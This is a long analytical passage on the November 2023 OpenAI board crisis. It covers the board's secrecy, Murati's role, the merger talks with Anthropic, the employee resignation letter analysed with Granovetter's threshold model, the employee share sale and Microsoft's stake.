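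The directors gave Murati a fuller explanation than they gave the staff or the public that week. During the night of Sunday to Monday, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". By then she was working for his return, and the directors were about to replace her. When Toner spoke to the Wall Street Journal in December, she still declined to discuss what had led to the dismissal.

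Murati's role may partly explain why the board said so little. She had supplied most of the evidence, so publishing the details might have exposed her as the source while she was running the company. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. The directors could have named her anyway, but that would have publicly identified an employee who had confided in them. They may also have worried about being sued for what they said. In one of his texts to Murati, Altman wondered whether the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him.

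### Was the secrecy justified?

The directors kept the plan from Altman because they thought he would defeat it. When asked why he had not sent Altman the memo, Sutskever replied that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Toner has since given much the same explanation for why the directors told so few people.

The fear was reasonable. Removing Altman from the board took four of six votes, so he needed to win back only one of the four directors, and Sutskever had discussed Toner's departure with Altman a few weeks earlier. Altman would also have been making his case as chief executive, with access to every employee and investor. Given what he achieved after he was fired, it is hard to believe that he would have accepted the plan quietly beforehand.

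Murati said in her deposition that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that the process was not transparent. The employee letter, which she was the first to sign, also complained about how the board had dismissed Altman. Employees who had known of no problem on Friday morning learned that afternoon that the board had removed their chief executive, and they had little reason to take the directors' word over his.

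Fear of a leak is a good reason not to consult hundreds of employees, but a much weaker reason for failing to prepare. The directors could have drafted a fuller explanation in private and asked the executives who had complained whether they would repeat their complaints openly. Once Altman knew, surprise no longer gave the board any advantage, and further delay in explaining the dismissal helped those who called it a coup. Whether a better-prepared board would have held out depends on how strong the pressures on it were.

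### Murati as interim chief executive

The board's public reasons for choosing Murati were sensible. She had been at OpenAI for five years, already led its research, product and safety work, and had experience in AI policy. The directors did not disclose that they also chose her because she shared many of their complaints about Altman.

She had raised some of these concerns with Altman directly. In a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and complained that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything at once. In her deposition she stood by these criticisms. She said Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite". But she called her concerns "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

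The directors seem to have taken Murati's private criticism as a sign that she would support them publicly, but she did not. According to Toner, Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and she did not see that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and thought she was waiting to see how events would turn out.

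Murati remembers those days very differently. She testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly. She said she knew throughout the confusion that she needed to provide stability and get the team working together again.

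Murati did little for the board, but her messages from the time show that she was busy on Altman's behalf. Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts about whether he could return. She passed on what the directors were telling her, including that they did not want his "hand on agi", and she hoped that Nadella could help undo their decision. The texts also refer to her having rehired Altman, apparently with D'Angelo's knowledge. As interim chief executive she might have put him back on the payroll, but only the board could reappoint him as chief executive.

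None of this makes Murati's testimony inconsistent, since she could supply evidence of Altman's faults and still think that sacking him overnight would be a disaster. Her claim that the possibility of a dismissal surprised her is harder to accept, because Sutskever says they had discussed it. Toner's strongest complaint is about what Murati kept from her colleagues. The staff who rallied to Altman that weekend saw Murati, the chief technology officer, rallying with them and did not know that the case against him had come largely from her.

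### The search for a successor

The board had promised a formal search for a permanent chief executive. By Sunday it needed a new interim one, because Murati, the first interim chief executive, was trying to bring Altman back. "They want to have a new ceo in place tonight," she texted him, adding that it would not be her. She described the board's choice, Shear, as "rando twitch guy".

Shear knew how to run a technology company. In 2007 he co-founded the business behind Twitch, which Amazon bought seven years later for nearly $1 billion, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. He had also been in the first group of founders at Y Combinator, which Altman later ran. Unlike Murati, he had no existing authority among OpenAI's staff. The board's silence soon became a problem for him too, and he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. When Altman returned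 two days later, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

### The merger talks with Anthropic

During the same weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and having Anthropic's leaders take over. Sutskever said in his deposition that the talks took place on Saturday or Sunday and that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a board call. The directors then held a call with Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the proposal but raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever could not recall what they were. The discussions ended quickly.

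A merger would have given the board an experienced chief executive and a team of researchers when it risked losing its own, but it would also have handed OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that, as he remembered it, Toner was the most supportive.

After the transcript became public, Toner wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute, which quotes her reply, reports that Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested it, but he testified that he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

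OpenAI's lawyer had an interest in making Toner look close to Anthropic. Just before raising the Toner article, she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about that organisation's links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections might explain how the directors and Anthropic could reach each other quickly, but they do not show who made contact first. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger. Who proposed the merger, and how seriously anyone apart from Anthropic took it, remains disputed.

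### A rushed process

Sutskever said of the preparation that "the process was rushed", and he attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had been considering the dismissal for a year, but most of that time went on waiting for the votes and collecting complaints. The directors put far less effort into checking those complaints, securing the support of the people who had made them, and working out what to tell everyone else.

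Sutskever also misjudged the staff. Hagey had written that he expected the employees to cheer. Sutskever said under oath that he had not expected that, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". By Monday he was trying to reverse the decision. Toner says that she and her colleagues knew the dismissal would be painful. When an interviewer asked her in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, she answered "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

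## The employees' threat to resign

Sutskever learned within hours that he had misjudged his colleagues. After Brockman quit on Friday 17 November, three senior researchers also resigned: Aleksander Mądry, Szymon Sidor and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. They had no public promise of work elsewhere, because Microsoft's announcement was still two days away. Pachocki's resignation in support of Altman must have been especially awkward for Sutskever, whose memo presented Pachocki as someone Altman had misled.

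### From four resignations to a letter

At a staff meeting that Friday, Sutskever defended the dismissal and denied that it was a hostile takeover. An internal memo then told employees that the board had not dismissed Altman for "malfeasance". The memo may have calmed people who feared a scandal, but it also ruled out the explanation most likely to convince employees that the board had to dismiss him.

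Over the weekend, many engineers threatened to leave unless the board reconsidered. The managers who would normally have urged them to stay wanted the same thing. Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were pressing for a new board, and Kwon told staff he was optimistic that Altman and Brockman would return.

The board ended that hope on Sunday night by choosing Shear. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response, and shortly before midnight Microsoft said that Altman and Brockman would lead a new team there. Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher made the employee letter public on Monday morning.

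Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories wanted every current director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. They also asked the board to appoint two new lead independent directors before resigning, and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. They needed the board to do this because only the directors could elect their successors.

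Much of the letter is about the directors' conduct since Friday. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the complaint that the board had never provided "any written evidence", although the leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts. According to the letter, that team had advised the directors that the "most stabilizing path forward" was for the board to resign.

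Murati and Sutskever, who both signed this complaint, had put together the written evidence for the directors. The complaint could still be accurate, because it was about what the directors had shown the leadership team.

### How many people signed

Published counts of signatures range from just under 500 to 747, mainly because people kept signing throughout Monday. Neowin reported nearly 500, and OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported 505. An updated version of Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave more than 730, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day.

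On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725". That minimum could have come from an earlier count, so it doesn't show that anyone had withdrawn. Many later accounts use 745 rather than 747, but both are about 97 per cent of the staff.

The early reports also used a different total for the workforce. Fortune (2023) described more than 500 signatures out of 700 employees, which would be over 71 per cent. The later and more precise total was 770, so the 505 early signatures represented about 66 per cent of the workforce. Around 240 more people signed later.

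Between 23 and 25 employees did not sign. Some may have supported the board, but others may have been on leave or thought that their job, such as one in the legal department, required them to stay out of the dispute.

### How such a threat spreads

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a group can do something that few of its members would have done alone. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Once that many have acted, the person judges that the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of zero acts without waiting for anybody.

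In a hypothetical company, ten employees, A to J, can all see how many people have signed a letter. A will sign even if nobody else has. B will sign once one other person has, C once two have, and so on up to J, who waits for nine. A's signature prompts B to sign, their two signatures prompt C, and eventually all ten sign.

Now suppose E wants to see five signatures instead of four. A, B, C and D sign as before, but then no one else does, because E and F are both waiting for a fifth name. The employer receives a letter with four signatures instead of ten, even though only one person's threshold has changed, and only by one.

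A single change can also restart the signing. Suppose J, previously the most cautious, hears about a good job elsewhere and signs without waiting for anyone. J's is the fifth name, so E and F sign. That makes seven names, so G and H sign, and then I does.

| Thresholds of A to J | Who signs | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Everyone | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, **5**, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | A, B, C and D | 4 |
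| 0, 1, 2, 3, **5**, 5, 6, 7, 8, **0** | Everyone | 10 |

If F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower, then F(n) people are willing to sign once n people have signed. The letter keeps gaining signatures as long as F(n) is greater than n, and it stops at the first n for which F(n) = n. In the second row, F(4) is 4 because nobody has a threshold of exactly four, so the letter stops at four signatures.

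The average threshold is 4.5 in the first row and 4.6 in the second. A manager who had surveyed the two workforces beforehand would have found almost no difference between them, yet one produces a unanimous letter and the other a minor complaint. Inferring from a nearly unanimous letter that nearly everyone felt strongly is therefore risky. Granovetter's model also helps explain Sutskever's mistake. He could have been right about how most individual employees felt about Altman and still wrong about what they would do together.

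At OpenAI, several things probably lowered people's thresholds for signing. The four who resigned on Friday showed that senior people were prepared to leave. Murati's name at the top of the letter made signing look less like insubordination, and Microsoft's promise of jobs made the threat less risky to carry out. Signing also became safer as the number of signatures grew, because the board could dismiss five rebellious employees but hardly 500. And employees who wanted to stay had less reason to do so as more colleagues said they might go.

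The model fits these events, but so do other explanations. The first published count was already close to 500, and without knowing when each person signed, it is impossible to tell how many were following others. Hundreds of employees may have decided independently when they woke on Monday to the news about Shear and Microsoft. Imitation is a more plausible explanation for the 240 or so who signed later, because they could see that most of their colleagues already had, though some may not have seen the letter sooner.

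### Why people signed

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, signed the letter even though she did not much admire how Altman ran the company. She testified at the trial that OpenAI had become more focused on products and had eliminated both of its long-term safety teams. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed at the time that his return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

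Campbell signed the threat to join Microsoft because she did not want to work there. Her case shows that someone with serious doubts about Altman could sign, but not how common such doubts were. She was also giving evidence for Musk, whose lawyers had reason to look for signatories who were not devoted to Altman.

Still, the best-supported motive is the belief that the company would collapse. Murati and Sutskever, who like Campbell had complaints about Altman, also described this fear under oath. All three may have preferred to remember themselves as rescuing OpenAI rather than taking his side. But people voiced the same fear publicly that Monday. The Guardian quoted a researcher who warned that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman came back.

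The belief could also be self-fulfilling. A company can usually survive losing its chief executive, but it may not survive if all its staff expect their colleagues to leave. An employee could therefore think Altman's dismissal was reasonable but, seeing that hundreds of others were ready to go, conclude that only his return would keep them together.

Loyalty best explains the earliest resignations, because on Friday there was no letter to sign and no public job offer, and few people could yet have thought the company was about to collapse. Loyalty is harder to measure among the hundreds who signed the letter on Monday. After the letter became public, many employees posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people." The posts showed solidarity and helped Altman's cause, but the sentence is about the staff and does not mention him.

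Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were waiting to sell some of their equity and the crisis had put the sale in doubt. The three witnesses didn't mention this motive, but few employees would be eager to give it as their reason, so the omission is weak evidence that it didn't matter. The motive also overlaps with the fear of collapse, because an employee whose savings were largely in OpenAI equity would lose both the savings and the job if the company failed.

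There is less direct evidence of pressure from colleagues. Signing was a public act in a company of 770 people, and by Monday evening very few had not signed. Some employees probably signed because of that pressure. But the high total does not prove it, because a widely shared fear could also have produced that number.

Toner said in 2024 that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had lost her board seat because of the revolt, so she had an interest in saying that the staff had not acted freely. Sutskever's memo provides some support for her claim. It had a section alleging "subtle retaliation" by Altman after Murati gave him critical feedback, but this was one of the allegations that Sutskever had not checked.

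Fear of retaliation probably didn't start the revolt. On Friday, the people who could punish an employee were the directors who had just fired Altman. By Monday evening his return looked much more likely, and a cautious employee might have worried about being one of the two dozen who hadn't signed. If so, fear would have mattered most among the late signatories, who turned a large majority into near unanimity.

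### What a signature was worth

Employees could sign the letter in a minute, but resigning would have meant giving up their salaries and unfinished research, and some foreign staff would have needed another employer to sponsor their visas. OpenAI's exit terms at the time also allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

The letter's wording left the signatories some room to retreat. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. They then said, more firmly, that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but none of them was legally bound to follow through. A person could sign hoping that the letter would succeed and that they would never have to decide whether to leave.

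The directors therefore could not safely assume that all 745 signatories would resign, but the threat could be frightening even if most of them stayed. If only one in three had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, almost a third of its workforce. The damage would also have depended on who left. A software company might survive losing 250 people spread evenly across its departments, but losing a much smaller group who knew how to train its largest models could stop its research.

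Friday's four resignations were stronger evidence than any signature that some people meant the threat, because those four had already given up their jobs. Campbell's testimony suggests that others might not have followed through. Someone who signed because she dreaded working at Microsoft may well have decided not to go there. She might still have left for a university or another AI company, which would have been no better for the board.

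The directors had no safe way to find out whether the employees would resign. They could refuse the demands and wait to see who left, but by then the people they most needed might have started work elsewhere. The settlement came before anyone had to carry out the threat, so nobody can know how many would have left.

The signatures showed that hardly anyone in the company was willing to side with the directors in public. That would have been a serious problem even if every signatory had stayed, and it could have made the board's decision unworkable. Shear would have had to run OpenAI through managers who had called for the directors to resign, and to persuade a hostile staff to work hard under a board they considered incompetent.

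### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired, signed a letter on Monday demanding Altman's reinstatement and the resignation of every director, including Sutskever himself. Shortly before the letter became public, he posted that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions", had never intended to harm OpenAI, and would do everything he could to "reunite the company".

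Sutskever explained his reversal at the trial on 11 May 2026. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He called it a "Hail Mary", a term for the long, desperate pass that a losing American football team throws at the end of a game.

News outlets disagree about what Sutskever meant by that phrase. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* seems to apply it to the dismissal. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*, which relies on Forbes, agrees with Observer that he was talking about signing the letter. The letter is the more likely meaning. He had been considering the dismissal for a year, so a last-minute gamble would be an odd description of it, and Fortune (2026) also reported that he signed to keep the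 company from being destroyed.

Sutskever's account makes him an unusual signatory. Reuters reported that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and other staff. The letter mentions the plan, so he must have known of it when he signed, assuming he read the letter. But according to his deposition, he had heard the executives tell the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

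Sutskever also had personal reasons. He had reportedly officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, and Brockman said the two had been "joined at the hip" until the dismissal. Sutskever told the court that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend, but his lawyer stopped him from saying what he had thought it was worth. Because of that stake, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them question him more aggressively. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway.

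In his testimony, Sutskever still defended his reason for supporting Altman's dismissal, although many people had taken his public regret in 2023 as an admission that the case against Altman was wrong. Wired's report, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026), also describes him criticising the other directors for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". His view of Altman apparently hadn't changed, though he had changed his mind about what the dismissal would do to OpenAI.

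The independent directors still had a majority after his reversal, but they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI and whom the researchers knew as a colleague. He had also written the memo. If the other three had published it to answer the letter's complaint about the lack of written evidence, they would have been relying on a man who had just said publicly that he regretted acting on it.

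### What the employees could take with them

If the staff had left, the nonprofit parent would still have controlled a company with a famous name, millions of users and some of the best AI models in the world. The remaining employees might have kept ChatGPT running for a time. But OpenAI's value depended heavily on its next models, and the people threatening to leave had most of the knowledge needed to build them. Engineers learn from failed experiments which methods work at a large scale and how to rescue a failing training run. Much of this is hard to write down, and new staff would have needed time to learn it.

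Wired describes a 2022 email in which Nadella, alarmed at how much the partnership would cost, called for a new agreement that would also give Microsoft OpenAI's "know-how". If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft en masse, they would have brought far more of this know-how than documents could.

The independent directors were hard to pressure financially because they would not personally lose money if OpenAI's value fell. But they cared about influencing how people built powerful AI, and they could do that only while the people building it worked for OpenAI. The nonprofit parent could not order those employees to stay, so their threat to resign could put pressure on the board.

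The directors could respond to the threat by hiring new researchers or trying again for a merger with Anthropic. They could also accept the loss, and Toner told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that this could be true in extreme circumstances, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

The Irish Times reported that the other three directors were still refusing to resign at the end of Monday, when the letter had 747 signatures, and that an internal memo described "intense discussions" about unifying the company. The settlement late on Tuesday gave the staff most of what the letter had demanded, but D'Angelo kept his seat on the board.

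## The pending share sale and employees' equity

Many of the employees who signed the letter had expected to sell part of their stake in OpenAI within weeks. The planned sale valued the company at about $86 billion, but Altman's dismissal put both the price and the sale in doubt. The employees' wish to cash in their shares is therefore a possible explanation for the revolt, and a simpler one than loyalty or belief in the mission.

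### How the units worked

Most start-ups pay staff partly in options or restricted stock units, which can become ordinary shares. OpenAI's profit participation units gave staff only a claim on future profits, as Sherwood News explains.

In 2023 OpenAI had no profits to pay out, so a unit was worth whatever a buyer would pay for the chance of profits later. OpenAI also capped each unit's value, reportedly at ten times the original. Under that cap, units worth $2 million when an employee joined could bring in at most $20 million.

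Employees earned their units gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. An employee who resigned would normally keep the vested units and lose the rest.

Suppose an engineer had vested units worth $1 million at the company's valuation in spring 2023. By October they would have been worth about $3 million on paper, ignoring any new units OpenAI had issued since. But OpenAI was private, so she couldn't sell them on a stock exchange. Its rules also let it decide who could take part in a share sale, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). She had to wait for a tender offer to turn her units into cash, and if OpenAI collapsed first, she would get nothing.

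OpenAI rarely held tender offers. CNBC (2024) counted three rounds in the company's history: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and the one that began in November 2023. An employee who missed a round could not be sure of another soon.

OpenAI would receive nothing from the sale. The investors would buy existing units, mostly from employees, and OpenAI would issue no new equity (CNBC, 2023). The company could therefore pay its bills without the sale, but employees who had planned to sell would not get the money.

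### The terms of the sale

Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm founded by Joshua Kushner, agreed in October 2023 to lead the purchase. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of holdings, "and conceivably more", from employees or other investors. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had committed about $100 million of this before the dismissal. By mid-November the sale was in its final stages, and the parties expected to complete it as early as December.

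The price had roughly tripled since the spring. *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* (Clark) gives a valuation of $27 billion for the sale around April. Thrive invested nearly $130 million at a $29 billion valuation in early 2023, according to *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023).

OpenAI's revenue had grown even faster than its valuation. Shontell puts revenue at about $50 million a year when Thrive first invested and $1.3 billion a year by the autumn. Investors had therefore paid about 580 times annual revenue in early 2023 and were now offering about 66 times. Even at that multiple, they would be paying mainly for future growth, which depended on employees who soon threatened to leave.

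### What an employee stood to gain

If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold the full $1 billion of shares in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million, more than a year and a half's pay even for the engineers reportedly earning $800,000 a year. This figure is only illustrative, because many employees could not sell and those who could held very different amounts.

Fortune (2024) describes a later sale open only to people who had received their equity more than two years earlier, and OpenAI seems to have had a similar rule in 2023. According to The Information, the company had about 400 employees early that year, so at least 370 of the 770 had joined since then and would have been too new to sell. If the other 400 had sold the full amount, they would have averaged $2.5 million each. Probably fewer than 400 qualified, because some of them had also joined within the previous two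 years.

A sale in October 2025 shows how unequal employees' holdings could be. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. About 75 of them sold $30 million each, the most OpenAI allowed, so at most an eighth of the sellers received about a third of the money. The distribution may have been different in 2023, but early employees probably still had far more to sell than recent recruits.

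Employees might have received less than $1 billion in total. That sum was an upper limit, and some of it could have gone to outside investors selling their own holdings. Employees could also keep their units in the hope of a higher price later.

### How the dismissal endangered the sale

The Information reported that by Saturday 18 November, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to go ahead, or expected a lower price if it did. Thrive had not yet sent the money and had signalled that Altman's departure would affect its next steps, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, citing Bloomberg.

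Thrive's signal was more credible than most of the threats that weekend, because Thrive would save money by following through. Few buyers would want to pay October's price for a company that had just lost its chief executive and might soon lose its researchers. Shontell adds that a tender offer is especially risky for the buyer, who would be among the last to be repaid if the start-up collapsed. Whether Thrive could have withdrawn depends on its contract, which is not public.

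In private, Kushner seems to have been gentler. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, phoned him within an hour of learning of the dismissal, expecting him to panic. Lightcap told Shontell that Kushner instead asked how he was doing and how he could help. Both men had reason to remember the call warmly, because Shontell's profile appeared after Altman's return had rescued the deal. Thrive was also among the investors pressing for that return.

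Several other investors were loudly saying they would write their holdings down to zero, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*. A write-down changes the value an investor records in its own accounts. It takes nothing from employees, and the investor can reverse it later. But an investor who had just valued its own stake at zero could hardly offer employees full price for theirs.

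These investors wanted Altman back, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but zero was not an absurd estimate. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's investors would have held claims on the future profits of a company with few people left to earn them. Microsoft would have acquired the workforce without paying those investors anything.

The outlook for the sale improved whenever Altman's return looked likely. The Information reported that by Saturday night the sale "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring him and Brockman back. The board appointed Shear on Sunday, which presumably put the sale in doubt again just before the employee letter. The sale was back on track once the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

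Some investors dropped out after the dismissal. Others covered their share once Altman was back, according to TipRanks, citing Bloomberg. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that employees got an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to sell. The sale was complete by 17 February 2024, at the same price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). OpenAI also opened the sale to former employees, according to Palazzolo and Victor's *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*.

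With Altman back, the crisis delayed the share sale by only a couple of months. It is harder to say what the sellers would have lost if he had not returned, because it is unclear whether investors valued Altman himself or cared mainly that his return kept the researchers at OpenAI.

### Did money drive the revolt?

Employees were weeks away from a rare chance to sell their shares, at three times the spring price, when the board fired Altman and made buyers hesitate. Even an employee with no strong feelings about Altman could have wanted him back just so the sale would go ahead.

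Money is a less convincing explanation for a threat to resign. Anyone who left would lose their unvested units and might not be able to sell the vested ones. CNBC (2024) reports that until June 2024, OpenAI excluded former employees who worked for competitors from its tender offers. A mass resignation would also have destroyed much of the value of the units that departing employees kept. An employee who cared only about the sale therefore had little reason to carry out the threat.

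By Monday, Microsoft's promise to match OpenAI employees' pay had made leaving less costly. The four who resigned on Friday had no such promise. They had probably been at OpenAI long enough to have substantial equity to sell, and they put it at risk before anyone had organised a campaign.

The newer employees' behaviour also counts against the sale as the main cause. At least 370 people had joined since early 2023, and at most 25 employees did not sign the letter, so at least 345 newcomers signed. They probably could not have sold anything that winter, but they did have units and could hope to sell them in a later round if OpenAI survived. Their signatures are therefore better evidence against a wish for immediate cash than against a financial motive in general.

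The signatories who later explained why they signed talked about saving the company. They would probably have said much the same whether or not they were also thinking about money.

Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, but the question was only about the Saturday after the dismissal. He still supported the board's decision that day, and the employee letter came two days later. His answer is therefore weak evidence of what he was thinking when he signed it.

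Sutskever's lawyer cited privacy when she stopped him from saying how much his stake was worth. Musk's lawyer argued that the amount mattered because it would show how much Sutskever stood to lose. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to keep the details secret apart from his lawyer's instruction. He also confirmed that his stake had become more valuable since he left OpenAI in 2024, so the $7 billion figure he gave at the trial is a poor guide to its value in November 2023.

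Money probably made employees more eager to have Altman back, especially those with large holdings and the right to sell, but that doesn't show that it drove the revolt. A list of who signed the employee letter, when they signed, and how much equity they held would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one.

### The exit agreements

The public learned of OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024 from documents leaked to the news site Vox, as Quartz reports. OpenAI had told departing employees they would lose even their vested units unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. One former employee who refused to sign believed refusing meant giving up equity worth several times their family's net worth, according to GadgetBlog's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*.

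OpenAI dropped the policy within days. It told former employees in a memo that they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed, as VCPost's *OpenAI Revokes Decision to Not Pay Former Employees* (2024) reports. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress the policy had caused. The company also said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but people who believed the threat had a reason to keep quiet.

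The following month OpenAI changed its rules on share sales so that current and former employees could sell up to the same limit. Current employees would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

The exit terms made it riskier to resign in November 2023, which is some reason to take the four resignations that Friday seriously. The terms do not show that anyone signed the employee letter out of fear, because they applied to people who left the company, not to those who stayed and refused to sign. Many employees may not have known about the terms, since people often see their exit papers only when they resign.

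The board also could not have used the terms to prevent a walkout, because an employee who wanted to join Microsoft could have signed the agreement and left with their vested units.

The agreements may have had more effect on people who had left before the crisis. Some of them might have been able to support the directors' claims about Altman while the directors were giving no examples. A former employee who had signed would have broken a legal promise by criticising the company, and might have expected to lose a large part of their savings. It is unknown how many stayed silent for that reason.

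## Microsoft's job offer

The employees' threat to quit was easier to believe because Microsoft had promised them jobs. Few companies could have made that promise to 770 people over a weekend, but Microsoft could because it already ran the computers they worked on and had a licence to use what they had built.

### What Microsoft had bought

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft received an exclusive licence to make products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. OpenAI also paid to use Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Microsoft could expect a share of OpenAI's future profits.

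In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft faced a serious risk of that outcome on the weekend after Altman's dismissal.

Microsoft had no say in who ran OpenAI, but it could block some other decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, describes a list of "Major Decisions" that required the limited partners' approval. The list included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Each partner's vote depended on how much it had contributed, and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had contributed 85 per cent of the money. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft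 executive who worked on the investments, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

If Microsoft's veto still covered mergers in 2023, the company might have been able to stop the merger with Anthropic that the directors were discussing that weekend. It is unknown whether the veto was among the practical obstacles that Anthropic's leaders raised.

The directors had one contractual power over Microsoft. If they declared that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, Microsoft would lose access to future models. Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 agreement had already removed this limit, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). But Piedmont Exedra and GeekWire date the change to the 2025 restructuring. Even if the directors still had this power in November 2023, it was of little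 use, because hardly anyone would have believed such a declaration about the models OpenAI had then.

In 2019, when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI, some of his team worried about Microsoft's access to the company's technology. They thought the first agreement gave Microsoft more access than Altman had told them, according to Hao's book as retold in 中国企业家杂志.

### Nadella's emails about self-sufficiency

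Nadella wrote to colleagues on 28 April 2022, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft." IBM had put Microsoft's software in its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later overtook it. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails, which publishes court exhibits, reproduces the message in its issue *OpenAI x Microsoft*. Nadella was happy to keep paying for OpenAI's hardware and running costs, of which he thought Microsoft had covered about 90 per cent. In return he wanted full rights to the intellectual property. He also wanted Microsoft's own people working throughout OpenAI's technology, so that Microsoft could be "self sufficient if need came".

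He sounded more worried in the July email that asked for OpenAI's "know-how". He complained that Microsoft was only "a very thin layer on top of NVIDIA", the chip maker, and that OpenAI had all the intellectual property. He expected a loss of $4 billion the next year and thought it made no sense to spend that much without "control of destiny". He wanted Microsoft to have its own team that could build large models without help.

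The agreements gave him part of this. Microsoft obtained its licence and the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. Those employees could learn a lot from their colleagues, but 20 people could not have replaced OpenAI's research staff.

Microsoft had also held back its own research to support OpenAI's. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build a separate supercomputer for each company, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called this "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would still have the licence and the machines, but few people with the experience to build the next model.

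### From one idea to a public offer

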